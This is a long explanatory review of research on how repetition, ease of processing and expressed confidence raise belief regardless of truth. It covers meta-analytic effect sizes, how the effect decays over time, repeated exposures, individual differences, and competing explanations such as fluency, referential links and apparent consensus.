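# How repetition, ease of processing and expressed confidence change belief regardless of truth

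## What does it mean for persuasion to be insensitive to truth?

People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before, when it is easy to take in, and when the speaker or writer sounds sure. Psychologists have studied the effect of repetition since the 1970s, and later work found similar effects for ease of reading and expressed confidence. These effects can strengthen belief in a false claim about as easily as in a true one, so habits that help people learn from each other can also leave them with mistaken beliefs.

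For example, the earliest experiment on repetition, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), used sixty plausible statements that most college students would not know to be true or false. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes one of them: "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials." This is false, because the capybara is a rodent.

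One experiment included a false statement about the capybara and a true one, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals." Suppose a reader sees the capybara statement on Monday in a clearly printed list of animal facts, and on Thursday a friend repeats it confidently over lunch. The reader will probably believe it more than on Monday. Repetition, clear print and a confident tone could raise belief in the lithium statement in the same way, because none of them depends on whether the statement is true. Asking for a page in an encyclopedia would distinguish the two, because the friend could produce one supporting the lithium statement but not the capybara statement.

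### The terms

A *truth-insensitive route* is a way of changing belief that works about equally well for true and false claims when both get the same treatment. Checking an encyclopedia is a different sort of procedure, and a little arithmetic captures the difference. Say a procedure changes people's average belief in true claims by ΔT points on some rating scale, and their average belief in false claims by ΔF points. Then

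truth advantage = ΔT − ΔF

which is how much more the procedure moves people toward true claims than toward false ones. With invented figures: if looking things up raises belief in true claims by one point and lowers belief in false ones by one point, its truth advantage is two points. If repetition raises both by half a point, its truth advantage is zero, even though people now believe more of everything. Psychologists also speak of *discernment*, the difference between the truth ratings people give to true items and to false items. A procedure's truth advantage is just the amount by which it changes discernment.

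The words "when both get the same treatment" matter because a truth-insensitive route leaves discernment unchanged when all claims are repeated equally often, but lowers it when mainly false ones are repeated. Much of the harm or good that repetition does therefore depends on the *exposure gap*, the difference between how often true and false claims are repeated to the same audience.

A route of persuasion can be insensitive to truth even when the people it influences are not. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports an experiment in which repetition raised the perceived accuracy of both true items and misinformation, by about 3 points overall. Participants rated true items about 33 points higher than misinformation, so they could tell the two apart quite well and were still influenced by repetition.

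The rise in a statement's judged truth that comes from having met it before is the *illusory truth effect*. In a review of 182 studies, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, found no reliable difference in its size between true and false statements. (Their raw estimate was somewhat higher for true ones, so "about equally well" is the right wording and "exactly equally" would claim too much.)

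*Processing fluency* is how easy a statement feels to take in. Researchers call it perceptual when it comes from legibility or sound, and conceptual when it comes from meaning. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* describes this as the difference between recognising a stimulus and elaborating on its meaning. Repetition increases fluency, and so does clear type. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people factual claims in black or yellow type on a white background. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that participants judged the yellow claims true at about the rate of chance and the black ones true more often, regardless of whether the claims were true.

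The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both, and Ben knows nothing about either, so Ava speaks with more confidence. Ben does well to go along with her even if she never gives her reasons.

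### How an experiment isolates repetition

In everyday life, claims that people hear repeatedly differ in many ways from claims they hear only once, so experimenters have to make the two kinds comparable. In the usual design, participants read or hear a set of statements during an *exposure phase*. Minutes or weeks later, in a *test phase*, they judge the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones.

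In the first experiment of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), each participant saw 16 claims about climate and weather for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of unrelated work, participants rated 32 claims on a six-point scale, including the 16 they had already seen. The researchers used two sets of claims and swapped them between groups, so that the claims repeated for one group were new to the other. This let them compare ratings of the same claim when it was repeated and when it was new, so that a difference in plausibility between the two sets would not be mistaken for an effect of repetition.

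*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) distinguishes between-items and within-items measures of the effect. A between-items measure compares ratings of repeated and new statements at test. A within-items measure compares a statement's rating at test with its rating at exposure. The two can give different results, partly because a within-items measure requires people to think about truth at exposure.

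Laboratories use scales of different lengths, so researchers usually convert the difference into a *standardized effect size*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. It is written d, or g when it includes a small correction for small samples. In one of Hassan and Barber's experiments, people rated statements from 1 to 6 a week after the exposure phase. Repeated statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76, a gap of 0.73 points. The standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, were 0.60 and 0.67, or roughly 0.64 combined. Dividing 0.73 by 0.64 gives a d of about 1.15.

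Hassan and Barber themselves report 1.00. That matches the result of dividing by a different spread, which is how much the gap between repeated and new statements varied from person to person. Both figures are legitimate descriptions of the same 0.73 points.

This is one reason to be careful when comparing effect sizes across studies. The spread depends on how many statements each person rates and how wide the scale is, among other things. Averaging fifty ratings per person cancels out much of the random variation, which shrinks the spread and inflates d. If the spread in that experiment had been 1.5 points, the same gap would have given a d of about 0.49. Ye and colleagues' pooled estimate for repetition is g = 0.37, which puts the average repeated statement above roughly 64 percent of new ones if ratings follow a bell curve.

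### Truer, or just more likeable?

A higher truth rating after repetition does not by itself prove that repetition affects judgments of truth in particular. It could also reflect the *mere exposure effect*, an older and broader idea. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing improves a person's attitude toward it, and that the thing only needs to be available to perception. Some of his evidence came from nonsense words and symbols. A nonsense word cannot be true or false, so seeing it again must increase something like liking.

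Fluency seems to raise many kinds of judgment. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, list liking, fame and frequency along with truth. So a person who rates the capybara sentence as truer the second time they encounter it might also rate it as more interesting and more important. The "truth" effect would then be one part of a general tendency to rate familiar things more highly. Most experiments cannot rule this out, as *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out, because they do not check whether other ratings rise too.

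The remedy is to ask for those ratings. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a design in which each statement is rated for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, in every combination of exposure and test. If only truth ratings rise, that is an illusory truth effect; if the others rise as well, the paper calls this an "illusory rating effect". Both of these papers apply the comparison to language models. For people, *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* gives telling evidence in its title. If repetition worked only by making statements pleasant, it would be hard to explain why it also makes them seem more fake.

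The illusory truth and mere exposure effects may have different causes. Many psychologists explain illusory truth by fluency, but *Mere Exposure*, a later review of the mere exposure literature, argues that perceptual fluency cannot explain the growth of preference. This disagreement is unresolved. Either way, coming to like a message is a different outcome from coming to believe it, and a study that measures one does not measure the other.

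### How people respond to a cue, and which claims carry it

Even if people respond to a claim's familiarity regardless of whether the claim is true, familiarity may still be evidence of truth.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked out the distinction in the 1950s in his lens model. People cannot directly observe many properties of the world, such as distance, intelligence or truth, so they infer them from cues they can observe. An object that hides part of another is always the nearer one. A finer-looking texture usually means a surface is farther away, but it can have other causes. Unkelbach and Greifeneder apply this model to fluency. The weight a person gives to a cue is its *cue utilization*. Its *cue validity*, or ecological correlation, is how well it predicts the property in a given environment, such as how well familiarity or confidence predicts truth. Because validity depends on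 the environment rather than the audience, people may give a cue more or less weight than its validity justifies.

Two separate questions apply to any cue. The first is about *response*, or whether the audience reacts to the cue differently when the claim is false. The second is about *distribution*, or whether true claims carry more of the cue than false ones. For example, someone who believes whatever looks familiar will do well after a year of reading sound reference books and badly after a year of reading chain letters. Their response is insensitive to truth in both cases, and only the distribution of familiarity between true and false claims differs.

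The examples people encounter can also be unrepresentative without anyone intending to deceive. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, cite research in which people judged how often homicide and stomach cancer cause death. Stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths, but newspapers covered homicide far more, so readers who judged by how often they had come across each would get the order wrong.

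Most laboratory studies of repetition repeat true and false statements equally often. This is the right way to study how people respond to repetition, but it removes any link between repetition and truth that exists outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach argue that this is partly why researchers have often treated reliance on fluency as an error. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) write that repetition alone "provides no new, probative information", but also that inferring truth from repetition is apt in a world where most of what people hear is true. A second hearing of the capybara sentence adds no evidence about capybaras, yet a general policy of trusting familiar claims might still make people's beliefs more accurate. Whether it does depends on who repeats the claims. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*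 gives advertisers as the obvious example of people who can repeat a misleading claim until consumers start to believe it.

Ease of processing is partly sensitive to truth, because some of it comes from the claim itself. Jiang and colleagues note that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and coherence is at least somewhat related to being right. But good colour contrast also makes a passage easier to read, whether or not its claims are true. A reader who finds a passage easy usually cannot tell which of the two made it so.

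Pulford and colleagues describe the confidence heuristic as resting on two assumptions. The first, about distribution, is that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know. The second, about response, is that listeners find confident speakers persuasive. Where the first assumption holds, a source has good *calibration*, meaning that how confident it sounds matches how often it is right, and listeners gain by deferring to it. That assumption requires the speaker and listener to have some interest in common. A used-car dealer who announces that a car is good for five more years may know more than the customer, but the customer has little reason to read the dealer's confidence the way Ben reads Ava's.

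### When a changed mind is a better one

A view that someone holds after a month of thinking and talking is often probably more trustworthy than their first reaction. But they will also have heard some claims repeatedly during that month, and repetition can increase belief in a claim whether or not it is true. Hasher and colleagues had participants rate statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, without giving them any arguments for the statements. Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the month, for true and false ones alike, while ratings of statements seen only once stayed flat.

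The capybara rating climbed along with the lithium rating, so the increase was not a sign of learning. Someone who saw only the lithium rating would have thought it was. To find out whether a longer process has improved people's judgment, we have to check whether discernment, the gap between their ratings of true and false claims, has grown. We also have to know how often they encountered each claim. A single belief growing firmer doesn't show whether judgment has improved, and the person who holds it has rarely kept count of how often they encountered the claim.

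## How much does repetition raise belief?

In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, people came to believe repeated statements more over a month. Half the statements in the second and third sessions were repeated from earlier sessions, and half were new. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, quote a false statement from the experiment, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies," and a true one, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too.

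Hasher's team asked people to rate the truth of the statements at every session. Later researchers found that an early truth rating tends to weaken the effect, so most now give people another task at first exposure, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Experiments on repetition also differ in many other ways, and their results vary widely, so it is hard to say how large the effect is.

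### The average over 182 studies

Ye and colleagues combined the results of 182 studies in a meta-analysis and estimated the effect of repetition on belief at g = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The studies were published between 1977 and 2025 and included 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed people a statement several times before the test, so 0.37 is the effect of a single earlier encounter.

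The figure includes a correction for small-study effects. In this literature, small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones. Repetition presumably doesn't work better on people who happen to be in small experiments. A likelier reason is that a small study reaches statistical significance only when its result comes out large, and researchers often leave non-significant results unpublished. (An earlier review found that 96 percent of studies of the effect reported significant results, which is suspiciously many.) Ye and colleagues fitted a line of the form

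effect size = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

where the standard error measures how imprecise a study is. The corrected estimate is b₀, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero.

This correction is less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. The calculation also requires the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements, which no article reported. The team had to fill in most of those values from other datasets, and the corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they used.

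The variation between results matters at least as much as the average. Ye and colleagues split it into differences between studies (a variance of 0.131) and differences between results from the same study (0.071). Together these give a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect of 0.37. If the underlying effects followed a bell curve, about one in five would be below zero. Some are below zero, because the pool includes experiments in which researchers told people that a statement was false. Differences in design accounted for about 37 percent of the variance between studies. Part of the remainder may come from the standardized scale, because the spread of ratings differs between studies. Since the average covers a mixture of designs, it is a poor guess for any particular one.

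The previous meta-analysis, *The Truth About the Truth* by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), covered 51 studies published up to 2006. It put the effect at about 0.5 on the between-items measure and 0.39 on the within-items one. The newer estimate of 0.37 corrects for small studies and includes more of some materials, such as social media headlines, so the drop from 0.5 does not mean that people have become harder to influence.

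A third figure, from the Truth Effect Database, is much higher. The database collects individual ratings from experiments with public data, and *An overview of TED* reports an uncorrected average of 0.70 across 49 studies. The overview warns that studies with open data are not a representative sample. The corrected 0.37 is the safest of the three figures, but the database is useful for putting the effect into everyday units. Where people answered "true" or "false", its fitted model implies that a typical person calls a typical new statement true about 50 percent of the time and a repeated one about 65 percent. On rating scales, repetition raised the average by about 8 percent of the scale, or roughly half a point out of seven. Both effects are probably overestimates because of how the database was assembled.

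### Trivia, headlines, opinions and rewordings

Most experiments use trivia or similar factual statements, for which Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41. For news headlines it was 0.17, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.34). The difference remained when they held other features of the experiments constant. They suggest that researchers choose trivia nobody is sure about, while many headline studies do not screen for this, so readers of headlines can judge by more than familiarity. The headline figure is probably the better starting point for questions about fake news.

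The comparison between true and false statements is more relevant to whether repetition raises belief regardless of truth. The average effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not reliable. The comparison also uses fewer than half of the effect sizes, because many studies reported true and false statements together.

Experiments in which the same people rate both true and false statements give a cleaner test. In the health experiment in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, repetition raised belief in true statements by 3.2 points out of 100 and in misinformation by 4.4, though again the difference was not reliable. Since true statements gain more in some data and false statements gain more in others, there is little reason to think that repetition favours true statements as such.

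Repetition can also make people rate opinions as more true, although it is not obvious what it means to call an opinion true. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, based on only 12 effect sizes. In three experiments with 552 people, Riesthuis and Woods found that the effect depended on what participants first did with the statements. When participants sorted them by topic, repetition raised truth ratings for opinions as it did for facts. When they had to say whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, the effect disappeared for the opinions they identified correctly, and it reversed for general opinions, as opposed to social and political ones.

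Rewording a claim does not seem to stop the effect. The average effect size was 0.36 for word-for-word repetition and 0.63 for repetition of the gist, but the second figure comes from just 16 effect sizes and the difference was not reliable. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) reports that the effect extends to statements that follow from the ones people saw. For example, someone who has read that river A is longer than river B, and B longer than C, may find it more believable that A is longer than C, even without having read that. The effect also did not differ reliably between statements people read and statements they heard, or between online and in-person participation.

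### How long does it last?

The two meta-analyses suggest that the length of the delay makes little difference to the effect of repetition. Dechêne and colleagues found average effects of 0.48 within a day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. Ye and colleagues found 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within the week and 0.25 after more than a week, but no steady trend after adjusting for other features of the experiments. The only reliable difference was that effects were smaller on the same day than later that week, the opposite of what forgetting would produce.

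Henderson and colleagues thought this odd, because every leading explanation of the effect relies on memory. They also noticed that nearly all the evidence on delay came from comparing different experiments with different people and tasks. So they varied the delay within one group. Participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. They then rated 16 of those statements alongside 16 new ones immediately, and did the same with fresh sets after a day, a week and a month. The researchers analysed data from 567 people. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements beat new ones by

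- 0.68 points immediately
- 0.39 points after one day
- 0.27 points after one week
- 0.14 points after one month.

About two fifths of the effect of repetition had disappeared by the next day, and about four fifths within a month. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the effect shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell.

This steep decline probably doesn't show up in the meta-analyses because the effect of delay depends on what people do at first exposure. Henderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect of repetition after ten minutes and a clear one after a week. In another, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Nadarevic and Erdfelder had asked for truth ratings at the start, which suppresses the effect for a while. When the two patterns are averaged, delay appears not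 to matter.

The experiment that varied only the delay is the better guide to ordinary exposure, in which people don't stop to judge whether a claim is true. But it is a single study of bland trivia and needs repeating with other material. It also measured only the effect that remains after one encounter, whereas people who meet a rumour once often meet it again within a month.

### What further repetitions add

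Until recently, few experiments had gone beyond three exposures. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked for truth ratings a week later. (All their statements were true, partly so that nobody would go home believing something false.) The averages on their six-point scale were:

| Earlier exposures | Up to 9 exposures (51 people) | Up to 27 exposures (57 people) |
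|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of exposures adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve did fit better than a straight line, but they found no reliable gain beyond nine exposures. The experiment had too few participants to show whether the curve stops rising at that point or keeps rising slowly.

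These participants completed hundreds of trials in about an hour, but people don't normally encounter rumours that way. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel instead texted American participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days, and participants replied to each by rating how interesting it was. On day 16, 435 people rated the truth of ten key statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the test itself.

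Belief kept rising through 16 viewings, by about a quarter of a point per doubling on a six-point scale. (The paper describes this as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, but the way it codes the variable makes each unit a doubling.) The gain for true and false statements differed by only 0.006 points per doubling. Going from one viewing to 16 takes four doublings, which adds about one point. True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones seen equally often. In the fitted model, people therefore believed a false statement they had seen 16 times about as much as a true one they were seeing for the first time. This break-even point depends on the ten statements used, and a set with more obvious falsehoods would have a wider gap between true and false statements.

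Sending the messages every few days instead of on consecutive days made no clear difference, but the comparison is not quite fair because the consecutive messages also came closer to the test. An older experiment by Arkes and colleagues found that belief stopped rising after the second of six sessions, possibly because participants rated truth in every session.

Hassan and Barber suggest that habituation may explain why the first encounter raises belief the most. Brain cells respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, and the drop is steepest at the beginning. If that drop reflects easier processing, then ease of processing should also increase most at the beginning, and so should belief.

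Fazio and colleagues studied this with a computer model of memory. Each time the model encounters a statement, it stores a copy with about 60 percent of the statement's features intact. To rate a statement, it compares the statement with everything in the store and adds up the similarities. Many close copies produce a strong signal, and the more that signal exceeds the usual level for other statements, the higher the truth rating. In the first version, every encounter left an equally good copy, so the tenth added about as much as the first, and the predictions did not match the data. In the second version, each new copy was poorer the more familiar the statement already was, which reproduced the flattening curve.

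This account is plausible, because people do pay less attention to what they have already read. But the researchers built the second version to produce a flattening curve, and they say that some other mechanism could be responsible. The comparison does show that the curve's shape can't be explained only by repetition making things familiar and familiar things seeming true.

### Can repetition help an absurd claim?

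Early reviewers assumed that repetition raises belief only when people are unsure whether a statement is true, because people who know the answer will use what they know. An experiment with statements like "The Earth is a perfect square" seemed to support this, since repeating them had no measurable effect on belief.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that repetition may have raised belief there too, without the measure detecting it. On their account, repetition adds the same amount to people's underlying belief in any statement, but their answer changes from "false" to "true" only when belief crosses a threshold. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose belief in a statement varies from person to person along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, people answer "true" when their belief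 is above zero, and repetition adds 0.3. For an uncertain statement with an average belief of zero, the share answering "true" rises from 50 to about 62 percent. For an absurd one with an average of −2.5, it rises from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. An ordinary experiment would miss the second increase, even though repetition added the same amount to belief in both cases.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a fine-grained scale and several repetitions to test whether repetition raises belief in highly implausible statements. They showed 232 people eight such statements, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs," five times each, then asked them to rate these and new statements from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Repeated statements averaged −41.2 and new ones −43.6 (d = 0.28).

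Repetition can slightly raise belief in even an absurd claim, so the effect does not seem to require real uncertainty. Whether repetition raises belief equally at every level of plausibility is harder to establish, because nobody can observe underlying belief directly and the answer depends on the shape one assumes for it. The practical result is rather reassuring, since people still thought that elephants were slower than cheetahs after five exposures.

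### Are some people more susceptible?

In the study by Henderson and colleagues, 85 percent of participants gave higher average ratings to repeated statements than to new ones. Lacassagne and colleagues used absurd statements, and only 53 percent of their participants rated the repeated ones higher, while 28 percent showed the reverse. Each person in that experiment rated just eight repeated statements and eight new ones, so chance alone will lead many people to rate the new ones higher. These results therefore don't show that some people are immune to repetition and others react against it.

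How much of a person's score reflects the person, and how much is noise? Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies to find out. They divide the real variation between people by the random variation between one person's ratings, and call the result γ. If each person rates L repeated and L new statements, the reliability of the scores is

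reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Reliability is the expected correlation between people's scores if they took the same experiment twice under identical conditions. The median γ was 0.41, and the median reliability was 0.62. At that γ, a reliability of 0.90 would require more than a hundred repeated statements per person and an equal number of new ones.

Low reliability makes real correlations look weaker than they are. If susceptibility to the repetition effect correlated at 0.30 with a perfectly measured personality trait, an experiment with a reliability of 0.62 would find a correlation of about 0.24 on average, which a study with a modest sample could easily miss. This may partly explain why some studies link the effect to a taste for careful deliberation or a need for firm answers, while others find no link with personality.

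People do seem to differ in how much repetition affects their beliefs. In the Truth Effect Database, the size of the effect varies more between people than between experiments or statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average effect is 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across people. These differences shrink with time. When Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed the data from Henderson and colleagues, γ fell from 0.54 in the immediate test to 0.04 after a month, so by then the scores were almost useless for identifying who was more susceptible.

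It is also unclear whether susceptibility to repetition is a lasting trait. Zajdler and Schnuerch know of only one direct test, in which people's scores a week apart correlated weakly or not at all. That experiment used only 20 statements of each kind per person, so the scores may have been too noisy to reveal any stable trait. For now, nobody can reliably predict whom repetition will sway most.

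### Sharing a claim and trusting its source

People who believe a claim more may also be more willing to share it. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* tested this with 160 people and health statements. On a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to share averaged 41.0 for repeated statements and 38.8 for new ones. The increase was about two points for both true statements and misinformation. A second experiment, in which 100 people imagined running a general-knowledge Twitter account, found the same pattern.

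The two-point increase in sharing is small compared with the 26-point preference for sharing true statements over false ones. Participants also only said what they intended to share, and did not post anything under their own names. Higher accuracy ratings statistically accounted for the whole increase, which is consistent with people sharing more because they believed more. However, the researchers did not manipulate belief separately, so this causal order is an inference. If it holds outside the laboratory, people persuaded by repetition become slightly more likely to repeat the statement to others.

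Repetition may also make the speaker more credible. In *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach paired repeated and unrepeated statements with different individuals. People found the individuals with repeated statements more credible. In a second experiment, this advantage carried over to new statements from the same individuals. A third experiment, with 180 people, found no such effect when participants had not first rated the statements for truth, but a fourth, with 435, found it whether they had or not. The evidence leans towards a real effect, but it is recent and comes from one team.

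Repetition can also make people trust a speaker less. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them. They therefore trusted him less, which lowered their belief in the claim again. People reading a list of trivia have no reason for that suspicion, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much an advertiser or politician gains by repeating a claim to an audience that has noticed the repetition.

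## Why does a familiar or easily read claim feel true?

Psychologists usually attribute the effect of repetition to processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to process. Others argue that the first encounter links a statement's ideas in memory, or that people take repetition as a sign that many others agree. Ordinary repetition experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that repeated statements will seem truer.

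### From easier reading to belief

According to the fluency account, reading the capybara sentence on Monday makes it easier to read on Thursday, because the reader has already recognised the words and worked out what they mean together. The reader feels this ease but attributes it to the sentence itself rather than to Monday's list, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true.

There is good evidence that people judge repeated statements faster than new ones. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) timed 47 students as they judged 96 difficult trivia statements. The students took 3.7 seconds on average to judge a repeated statement and 4.4 seconds to judge a new one.

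Whether people notice how easily they process something, and rely on that ease, seems to depend on what they expected. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) describes an experiment in which people read words and nonwords aloud and said which ones they had seen earlier. People took longer to process nonwords that sounded like real words, such as "phrawg", than ordinary words, but were more likely to say wrongly that they had seen them before. Wänke and Hansen explain this by saying that "phrawg" is surprisingly easy to process for something that looks so odd, and that people respond to the surprise more than to the ease. Similarly, they report a 2009 experiment in which repeated statements seemed truer when mixed with new ones, but not when people saw only repeated ones.

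The weakest part of the account is the idea that people overlook where the ease comes from. People don't have to forget their first encounter with a claim for repetition to make it seem truer. In an experiment in Roggeveen and Johar's *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity* (2002), participants correctly said whether they had seen a claim before more than 94 percent of the time, but still rated repeated claims as truer. The paper also describes a 1979 study by Bacon in which the effect was slightly weaker, but still present, when the experimenter told people which session the repeated statements came from.

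Recognising a statement may even make it seem truer. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, note that people typically rate statements they judge to be old as truer than those they judge to be new. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants judged 65 percent of the statements they thought were old to be true, compared with 46 percent of those they thought were new. A defender of the fluency account can answer that people may remember a statement without connecting that memory to how easy the statement is to process. But people may also consciously reason that if they have heard a claim before, there is probably some truth in it.

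A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues argued that, if the fluency account is right, repetition should increase belief less after a few minutes than after a few days. The reviewer reasoned that ease of processing should stop influencing people if they attribute it to repetition, and that they are most likely to do so very soon after first encountering a claim. The meta-analysis did find somewhat smaller effects on the same day than later in the week. But in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues that varied only the delay, the effect was largest immediately, contrary to the prediction.

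In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) use a model in which people sometimes rely on remembering the statement, which they can control, and sometimes on fluency. They conclude that repetition automatically increases fluency, but that people do not interpret or use that fluency automatically.

### Linked ideas and apparent agreement

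In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) argue that people judge a statement true when the items in memory it refers to, which they call references, are coherently linked. For example, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" refers to capybaras, marsupials and size. A reader who has never thought about these together has little in memory that connects them. Reading the sentence creates connections that agree with it, so the sentence fits when the reader sees it again and checks it against memory.

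This referential account predicts that repetition will also affect belief in sentences the reader has never seen. A new statement should seem truer if it fits the stored links and less true if it conflicts with them, even if it uses nearly the same words as the earlier statements. There is some evidence for both effects. Zhou and Ding found that people were more likely to believe statements they could infer from what they had read. Bacon's study, as Roggeveen and Johar describe it, found that people gave lower truth ratings to statements they thought contradicted earlier ones. If only familiar words mattered, the contradictory statements should have received higher ratings.

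However, these findings don't rule out fluency. A contradiction is probably harder to process than a statement that fits, and people might believe it less for that reason. The referential account may then explain where much of the ease comes from, with ease still being the cause of belief. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) treats the referential account and conceptual fluency (ease that comes from meaning) as making the same predictions in its experiments.

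According to the consensus account, someone who has heard a claim three times may assume that three people believe it, and agreement among several people is usually better evidence than one person's word. If this is right, three speakers should be more persuasive than one speaker repeating the claim three times. The other two accounts predict no difference, since the listener processes the same idea equally often in both cases.

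Only the fluency account predicts that clear print alone will make a claim seem truer on a first reading. Clear print doesn't connect capybaras with marsupials in memory or suggest that anyone else agrees.

### Does clear print make a claim more believable?

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile," half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The letters were either blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, or green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The more visible statements seemed truer to the students. Silva and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.13, about a quarter of the 0.49 they cite for repetition.

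*Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth* (Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, 2007) added a change of contrast. As Wänke and Hansen describe the experiment, people read a series of statements in high or low contrast, then one more in the same contrast or the other. High-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed, which fits the idea that people respond to unexpected ease. The effect was much larger this time (d = 0.51).

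Photographs seem to affect belief in a similar way. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that when people saw some claims with photos and others without, related photos made claims seem truer and unrelated photos made them seem less true. Neither kind of photo had an effect when each person saw only one kind of pairing. The researchers think that related photos also help people imagine evidence for a claim, so the study doesn't test ease of processing alone.

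Researchers have found similar effects with other sources of ease. Silva and colleagues cite studies in which people rated sayings as truer when they rhymed, and statements as truer when people had first seen related words. Much of the case for the fluency account rested on such findings, because they suggested that repetition matters only as one way of making a statement easy to process.

But the evidence on colour contrast was never very consistent. The effect sizes that Silva and colleagues collected range from 0.13 in the original experiment to between 1.09 and 1.65 in a later one. They also mention a study of easy-to-read and hard-to-read type that found no reliable overall effect. Differences in design may explain some of this variation, but we would also expect results this scattered from small samples and selective publication.

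Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, then ran two online studies based on the experiment by Hansen and colleagues. They varied how many statements in a row appeared in the same contrast, to make a switch more or less surprising. In one condition, participants also calibrated the colours, presumably because people at home use different screens. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so high contrast did make reading easier. But neither high contrast nor an unexpected switch to it made statements seem truer.

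Aktepe and Heck also combined their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis, and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. The effect may still exist, perhaps only under certain conditions. But their failure to find it is hard to dismiss, because the manipulation did make people read faster but didn't change their belief in the claims.

### Were contrast and repetition a fair comparison?

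Some psychologists conclude from results like these that how easily people understand a claim affects belief more than how easily they see the words. The reviewer of Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis objected that this doesn't follow, because nobody had matched the two manipulations for how easy they made the claims feel. A slight change of colour might increase the feeling of ease much less than repetition does, and it should then have a smaller effect on belief whichever kind of ease matters.

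The comparison between contrast and repetition was probably unequal, as the reviewer suggested. In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, repetition shortened response times by about 0.70 seconds per statement, while high contrast shortened them by about 0.28 seconds. Response times are only a rough guide to how easy a statement feels to process, because they include the time people spend deciding.

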